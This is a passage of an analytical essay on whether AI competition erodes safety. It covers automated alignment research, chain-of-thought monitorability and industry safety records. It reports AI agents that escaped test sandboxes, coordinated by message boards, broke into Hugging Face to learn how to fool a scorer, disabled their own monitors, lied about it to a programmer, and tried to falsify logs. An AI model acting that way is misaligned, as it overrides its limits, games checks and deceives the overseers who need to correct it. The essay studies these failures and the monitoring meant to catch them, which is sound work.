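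Another AI reviewed the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance and found many of the flaws that the human graders later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks wouldn't have helped. If they are right, a longer delay would do little for research that such agents do alone, because the agents lacked the judgement to abandon a bad approach.

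Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, and they have published the evidence so others can check their reading of it. But they haven't yet tested Anthropic's newer Opus 5 or its stronger Fable 5, so they can't say how long these weaknesses will last.

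The two studies are compatible. Opus 4.8 did very well when an automatic score showed every hour or two whether it was improving, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress. The set-ups also differed in other ways, but the score probably explains much of the difference in performance.

### How much of alignment comes with a score

Yudkowsky worries about an AI strong enough to do serious damage. Researchers can't safely test such an AI, so they have to judge it from substitutes such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hard-to-supervise task, one without clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that such tasks are particularly common in alignment. A capability researcher, by contrast, can usually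 train a model, measure whether it has improved and adjust the training.

Combining results is another such task. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves well for that reason, the chance that all three miss it is at least 5%, about fifty times higher. Each result could be correct and the overall conclusion still badly wrong. Agents that share the same training are more likely to share a blind spot, so Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as agents take over the research.

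Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. When developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some will be mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how common such mistakes would be, but their argument implies that a company could speed up its safety research and become more confident in its model without being any safer.

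In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful because he divides the work differently. He thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to check because often people can only do so by thinking about it. He proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest, for example by studying how well training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. If this works, the share of alignment research that AI can speed up will grow.

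*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* also reports a step change in how useful agents became over six months. The researcher who wrote it considers their own work more conceptual than most safety research, and so expects larger gains elsewhere. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that the share of safety research that stays slow may be smaller than people assumed a year ago. The researcher nevertheless opposes pushing capabilities until AI is extremely useful for alignment and then stopping, because development takes longer to stop the more momentum it has.

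Carlsmith doesn't think automating alignment research removes the need to hold back. AI systems that can do this research as well as top human experts might arrive with too little time left to use them, or companies might not give them enough computing power.

### Which research gains more

No published measurement settles whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. Capability research gets better feedback, which suggests that AI speeds it up more. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason, and OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment and safety will keep pace. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to automate work that improves their products. But shortages of computing power probably hold back capability research more, since testing a new way to train a large model takes far more than half an hour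 on one GPU.

Developers could try to train AI specifically in the skills that alignment needs, such as conceptual reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises the objection that whatever holds back alignment research also holds back capability research. Kirgis and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since an agent that reliably abandoned bad ideas would be useful for both.

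An improvement that helps both alignment and capability research can still narrow the gap, because alignment research has more slow work left to automate. Suppose better judgement raised the share of work that AI can speed up from 80% to 95% in alignment research and from 95% to 98% in capability research. In the earlier example, the capability work would then take about 4.1 months and the alignment work about 4.7. Alignment would finish about two weeks late, instead of nearly six months. Developers could close that gap with a very short delay, but they would also have far less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

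The length of each experiment may matter as much as the agents' ability. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods in two days because each needed only half an hour of training. Harder faults might appear only after a model has been working for days. If each trial took five days, five agents would need 30 rounds, or 150 days, to try 150 methods. A company with enough computing power could run all 150 at once and finish in five days, but then the agents couldn't use the results of one trial to improve another. In a small check on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17% when they couldn't, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. A company with 50 days before a rival's launch would have time for only ten rounds, so to try all 150 methods it would have to run more trials at once and learn less from each.

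## Whether warning signs are acted on in time

Developers also learn from failures they didn't plan, but capabilities keep growing while somebody notices a failure, reports it, finds its cause and fixes it. The longer this learning loop takes, the more they grow:

growth before the fix = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If developers get from a failure to a fix in a tenth of the time capabilities take to double, capabilities grow by only 7% before the fix is ready. If developers need the full doubling time, they apply the fix to models twice as capable as the one that failed, and it may not work on them.

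A fault can also get worse while it goes unaddressed. OpenAI later discovered that it had rewarded, and so reinforced, cheating during a training run that helped produce the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### Eight weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards its customers' models have, in environments it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they took credentials and copied private code. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

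| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the tests can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service |
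| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
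| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |

Some OpenAI staff had seen the message board more than six weeks before the attack, so Mowshowitz's claim that the company learned of it only afterwards is not quite right. On 27 June, responders traced the alarm to agents using the board but still let the tests run. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. They repaired the service without addressing why agents were misusing it, and the agents had a new board within three days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

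Acting in May might have prevented the attack. The model that led the attack was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so closing them sooner might also have kept it from learning to use them.

OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so they may do less well on a kind of failure it hasn't seen.

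### Why the agents attacked

Developers need to explain an incident correctly to choose the right fix, and OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in their investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

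Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the answers by other means, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents reached their answers, so they could have passed with the ones they had.

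A company can keep agents from stealing answers by locking the answers away, but that wouldn't stop agents from attacking someone else's systems to learn how to deceive a scorer. In its August account, which is closer to METR's, OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

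Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't examine the failures during training or how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the evidence about what staff knew in May and June comes mostly from OpenAI's own account.

### Failures that nobody saw

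On 18 June, another OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had recorded the breach.

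The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff didn't find the message until about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

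Anthropic had missed similar failures for even longer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, starting in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

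Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Because the search was so short, nearly all of the delay came from not starting it sooner. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That's fair where a model mistook a real target for part of the exercise, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real, though Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

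### What can change in 84 days

METR's task horizon gives a rough idea of how much capabilities grow during such delays. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working day, though it may finish them much faster than a person would.

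If horizons double every four months, or about 122 days, they grow by a factor of 2^(84/122), or about 1.6, in 84 days. An incident involving a model with an eight-hour horizon would then reach the victim when the best models could handle 13-hour tasks. The same calculation gives these results for the other delays:

| Delay | Days | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, until OpenAI links it to its agents | 9 | 1.05 times |
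| Staff first see the message board, until OpenAI stops the tests | about 54 | 1.4 times |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal, until OpenAI emails the agency | 84 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, until Anthropic finds it | 85–114 | 1.6–1.9 times |

To keep the growth below 10%, a developer would have to get from failure to fix in about 17 days.

The four-month doubling time is uncertain. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range, so nobody can measure the recent trend well. Over 84 days, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.3 if they double every seven months, or 1.9 if they double every three.

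A model that can do tasks 1.6 times as long also won't necessarily cause 1.6 times as much damage. And a company's models improve in jumps rather than a little every day, so a developer that takes 84 days to fix a fault may still be in time if it trains no stronger model before then, while one that takes two weeks may be too late if it starts using a new model after one week.

### Whether the warnings worked

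The July attack quickly changed practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI blocked the test on the day it linked its agents to the attack, and five days later it stopped all training of the model that had led the attack. By late August, it required models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to have their reasoning monitored whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it began its search, and both companies later paused some training. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to find failures it had missed for months, which is a good argument against secrecy.

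OpenAI also searched its own records, which is how it found the Medicare breach. By the start of October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Financiarul's Romanian-language article *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) counts 19 incidents on the company's reporting page. Most of these incidents happened in May or June, so their late appearance mainly shows that OpenAI had started looking, not that nobody learned anything from July.

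The failures after July are more worrying. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent switched off alerts meant for the security team on 3 October. It also reports that three days later, another agent removed its own monitor and told a programmer that it hadn't.

OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, so it had become much faster at disclosure, but it still had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that fully investigating an incident and its root causes could take weeks or months. If it took three months, task horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 before the developer knew what to fix. Prompt disclosure helps others protect themselves, but it doesn't make the cause much easier to find.

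Future warnings may also be harder to notice. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in July were easy to notice because they knocked out an internal service and wrote openly about what they were doing. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. If more capable agents got better at falsifying records, developers might not find out anything had gone wrong.

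### What caused the delays

Most of the lost time came from failing to detect problems. Anthropic didn't know its tests were connected to the internet, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack well after it had been contained. OpenAI's dates support this. The alert on 19 July came six days after the break-in ended, and it concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems.

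On 27 June, staff had received the alarm and knew roughly what the agents were doing, so poor detection doesn't explain why they let the tests continue. They apparently didn't see how serious the situation was. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left too much to the judgment of the people on call.

The delay of at least 29 days in the Medicare case had a different cause, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. During that time it published its Hugging Face report and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for a release, so it may have wanted to avoid another scandal. It may also have wanted to finish its checks first. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with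 partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

Another case offers better evidence of secrecy. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. A day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, in which its agents had written to outside websites (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour and published one on 16 September. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track for security reasons. Those reasons can justify keeping a weakness from the public until somebody has repaired it, but they don't justify keeping it from the victim.

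Competition could have contributed to all of these delays. A company in a hurry has less time to read logs, more reason to restart a test two days after an outage, and more to lose from bad publicity. But a company without rivals could also underestimate what its models can do, or misunderstand a contractor. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face wasn't meant for release, so no launch depended directly on its tests.

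OpenAI's internal messages from 27 June and from before the restart on 7 July would be much better evidence, and some may come out in court. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California is suing OpenAI over the attack. The state alleges that the company missed warnings and lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It still has to prove this, but the case could force OpenAI to hand over messages that show whether anyone kept the tests running for fear of falling behind.

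## Whether competition favours AI that is harder to read and control

The people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, according to one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Future models may not write down their reasoning. If a design that is harder to read or control also works better, companies may adopt it even though they would all prefer the safer one.

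### How the less safe design can win

Suppose two companies sell coding agents whose reasoning people can read. One finds a design that does the same work at half the cost but reasons in a form nobody can follow. That company can now undercut its rival, which has to copy the design or lose customers. Once both use it, neither has an advantage, and both understand their models less well than before. They would be better off if they had agreed to keep the old design, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

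The essayist Gwern Branwen made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives information, as a map app suggests a route, and people decide what to do with it, while an agent acts by itself. Some people hoped that developers could avoid most of the danger by building only tools, but Branwen expected agents to outcompete tools for two reasons. First, human checks are slow, so as long as a company keeps them, they limit how much it gains from faster AI (Amdahl's law). Second, an agent can learn more efficiently because it can choose which data to study or when to look something up. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering, so with enough training it should perform at least as well.

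The economic part of this prediction has held up well. Companies now sell agents that write software and fill in forms, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand. The part about learning is harder to judge because today's models get much of their ability from predicting fixed text, without taking actions. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents.

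*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the argument to other traits. AI designs vary and companies copy the successful ones, so traits that help a design succeed become common, whether or not anybody wanted them. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks also expects companies to check their agents carefully at first, then stop after months of finding no problems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

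The comparison with evolution is only partly useful, because people choose which designs to copy. Suppose an opaque design starts with 5% of the market, and the ratio of its customers to everyone else's grows by 10% with each generation of models. It would take about 31 generations to reach half the market, or nearly eight years at four generations a year. If every rival copied the design, it could take over the market in one generation. Most of the danger therefore comes from copying, which companies could agree not to do.

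### Why people can read a model's reasoning

Readable reasoning is a good test of the selection argument, because it helps with safety and developers could save money by giving it up.

A language model passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. What a late layer works out can reach an earlier layer only through the text the model has written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long series of steps that depend on earlier ones has to pass through that text, much as most people need paper for long division. Models also write down a lot that they could have worked out without writing. This extra text helps an overseer too, but it's less dependable because a model could stop producing it.

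Models' written reasoning is often surprisingly frank, and models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, during coding tasks. They found that this could catch cheating far better than watching only what o3-mini did. A weaker model can therefore help oversee a stronger one, which developers will need if models become more capable than people.

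Models are frank in their reasoning partly because developers usually reward only the final answer, so hiding its intentions there earns a model no extra reward. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to preserve this frankness, because the company would come under pressure to train the reasoning to look nice if users could read it. OpenAI also wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. In this case, hiding the reasoning served both commercial secrecy and safety, since OpenAI itself could still read it.

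Korbak and colleagues call the arrangement fragile and describe several ways to lose it. With much more reinforcement learning, the reasoning could drift away from ordinary language, because nothing rewards the model for staying readable. If developers train the reasoning directly, for instance to be shorter or less offensive, the model could learn to leave things out. Training only the answers can have a similar but weaker effect, since the same network writes both. A new architecture could also let the model reason at length in its internal numbers instead of in words.

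Price competition makes some of these changes more tempting. Long reasoning costs money and keeps customers waiting, so a company has a reason to reward short reasoning. Haste can also cause accidental damage. Anthropic, for example, found that it had mistakenly rewarded models for their reasoning in some training runs.

A model's written reasoning can be readable but incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A model that did more of its thinking in internal numbers instead of text could keep writing clear English while its coverage fell.

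### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that test whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. In some, researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the model used it. In others, they use maths problems with only a few possible solutions and ask the monitor which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score is the share of cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

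In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, reinforcement learning did not make models meaningfully harder to monitor.

The evaluations also showed that a developer can run a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a large one that thinks briefly. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power, a drawback OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. Using that extra power to let the large model think for longer would produce slightly better answers. Customers would notice the better answers but not the easier monitoring, so a company in a close race has a reason to choose the large model. OpenAI trained each model only once and didn't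 measure how much longer customers would wait, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

A cheaper option is to question a model after it has answered, for example by asking whether it did anything sketchy. A company would need to pay for this only when it wanted a closer look. OpenAI found that the reasoning behind the reply often contained more information than the original reasoning, though the reply itself disclosed less.

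Better performance doesn't always make models harder to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compares performance with readability in small open models and finds only a weak and variable relationship. In one four-billion-parameter model, versions better at maths were harder to monitor on maths, but versions better at coding were easier to monitor on code. If frontier models behaved this way, a race for capability wouldn't steadily make reasoning less readable.

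### The decline in Astra

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI described the change as a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. These results suggest that frontier models may behave differently from those in OpenAI's reassuring research from earlier in 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

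Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He had called such monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work.

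He gives several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 warning, now works at OpenAI and likewise attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to direct training of the reasoning or a change of architecture. Mowshowitz doubts that this fully explains the decline, because it was larger than anyone would have expected from earlier models.

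If OpenAI is right, the selection argument needs changing, because models would become harder to read simply by becoming more capable, even if no company chose an opaque design. A company without rivals would eventually have the same problem, but racing would bring it sooner and leave less time to develop another way of checking models, such as training monitors on their internal activity. Mowshowitz considers this worse than companies choosing opaque designs, since a developer could reverse a bad design choice but would find it much harder to give up capability.

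### Whether anyone has given it up

As of September 2026, no frontier developer appears to have abandoned readable reasoning for commercial reasons. OpenAI's Astra model comes closest. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", as The Information had revealed a few days earlier. The model passes information through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next token. These repeated passes are a kind of reasoning, but they leave no text behind.

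How much this matters depends on the number of passes. If a model with 100 layers runs 50 of them twice, it has 150 steps of computation before each token, which isn't very different from a somewhat bigger ordinary model. If it runs those 50 layers twenty times, it has 1,050 steps and much less need to write out its reasoning. Pachocki says the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would put Astra near the harmless end of this range, though outsiders have no evidence for it beyond his statement.

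Companies have a strong commercial reason to adopt looped models. Kahn reports studies in which these models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20%. So a company that monitored an ordinary model would use 1.2 units of computing power where a rival with an unmonitored looped model used 0.5 or less. The savings may well be smaller in frontier models, and Kahn doesn't say which studies the figures come from. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Companies with cheap rivals that close behind them will find it hard to ignore a big saving.

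Several of Kahn's sources worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to organise an industry standard. Pachocki shares part of this fear, and said he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting", in which rivals abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believe OpenAI has done so.

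Companies also have selfish reasons to keep a model's reasoning readable. They use it to find broken tests and catch models cheating in training, and a model nobody can debug is a poor product. But each company bears only part of the harm if an unreadable model escapes control, so companies will probably protect readability less than everyone would like.

The 2025 paper had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they wrote as individuals and didn't commit their employers. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing an architecture. OpenAI has done much of the measuring and publishing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also promises in its system card for Astra not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. He complains that the promise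 is too vague to set an example for rivals.

### What safety training costs

By the same selection argument, competition would favour safer models if they also performed better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence that they can. It reports that Astra scored 72.6% in a simulation of computer work, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. In other tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so safety training could have lowered Astra's performance while other improvements more than made up for it. To measure the effect of safety training properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it.

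Experiments on small models come closer to that. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, reduced all ten faults without clearly harming the general abilities the evaluator checked. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, by contrast, training on instructions made a 1.5-billion-parameter model highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

Earlier results also show a loss of performance that developers could mostly avoid. In 2022, OpenAI found that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human feedback made it worse at some tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduced the loss. People still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before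 this kind of training and 74.0% after it.

These figures all concern faults that people could already measure. Nobody knows what it would take to train away a hidden goal, because there is no reliable way to tell whether the training worked.

### Better behaved and harder to inspect

Customers want AI that does what they ask. OpenAI advertises Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and tells buyers they can delegate work to it with more confidence. Competition could favour obedient AI, much as people bred dogs for obedience.

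OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains good evidence that it sometimes does. OpenAI gave its models realistic office tasks in email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra.

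| Outcome in OpenAI's office tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Users normally get the version in the last row, so the improvement they see is smaller than the headline figure. OpenAI also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which makes its success in this test less surprising. In another test, which OpenAI built after training, models ran into a barrier such as a refused login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This suggests that the better behaviour carries over to some new situations, though 19% is still a lot.

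A model's behaviour can improve while the model becomes harder to inspect, because developers train behaviour and written reasoning differently. Developers can easily detect and penalise an unauthorised purchase, and customers complain about it. Nobody is annoyed when a model leaves out a line of reasoning, and developers avoid directly rewarding written reasoning because the model might learn to write whatever they want to read. Meanwhile, as a model becomes more capable, it can do more without writing anything down.

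The effect on safety depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often monitors miss it. If, for illustration, monitors missed 10% of Sol's misaligned outcomes and 55% of Astra's, about 1.9% of cases would go wrong unnoticed with either model, so Astra's better behaviour would not reduce unnoticed failures. With the instructions that users normally get, monitors would only have to miss 27% of Astra's misaligned outcomes to cancel the gain.

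Less readable reasoning also makes some evidence of good behaviour harder to trust. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with Astra and counted about half as many serious signs of misalignment as with Sol. But it judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, so the fall could come partly from better behaviour and partly from less revealing reasoning. The office tests avoid this problem because they count what the models did. However, they can't show whether Astra behaved well because it had learned to respect limits or because it suspected a test, and OpenAI would normally check its reasoning to find out.

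## What competition did to safety in other industries

Frontier AI companies have competed for only a few years, but airlines, garages and hospitals have competed for decades and have left records of crashes, faked tests and deaths. Those records show that competition has made some firms more careless and others more careful, though they can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Most of this research compares firms that have many rivals or little money with firms that have fewer rivals or more money. A smaller part examines people working under time pressure, which is closer to racing in AI.

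### Airlines short of money

In 1978 the United States deregulated its airlines and let them compete on fares. Many people feared that the airlines would spend less on maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines with lower profits have more accidents, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An accident meant any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged a plane.

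An accident can itself ruin an airline's profits, so Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, changes in aviation over time and flying in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Her model is

expected accidents = flights × e^(−0.97 × operating margin + other factors),

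where the operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. If the margin rises by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in her data, the accident rate falls by about 7%, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights.

This estimate falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so it is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profits and safety. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. She suggests that large airlines could raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, supervised them more closely.

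Recessions can also lower profits, so the years after airline deregulation in 1978 are a better test of how competition affects safety. Rose found no rise in accident risk after deregulation, and accident rates fell substantially over the 30 years as a whole. The government had stopped regulating fares, but the FAA still enforced its safety rules, which may be why price competition did so little damage.

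A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by the management scholar Madsen, found a more complicated link between profits and accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or below their recent results. For every 10% by which an airline beat or missed its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely.

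The most dangerous airlines were the ones close to their target. One possible reason is that an airline slightly short of its target can still reach it by saving a little on safety, while one far below it can't. Madsen doubts that managers make this choice consciously. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions most if its nearest rival is close behind.

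### Garages that pass dirty cars

The best data on the effect of extra rivals come from New York State, where private garages test cars' emissions for the government. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests done by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price.

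Garages could compete by being lenient. A garage earns little from a test but a lot from repairing the same car for years, and the owner of a car that failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year. Faking a pass was also fairly easy, because a mechanic could erase the fault codes stored in the car's computer shortly before the test.

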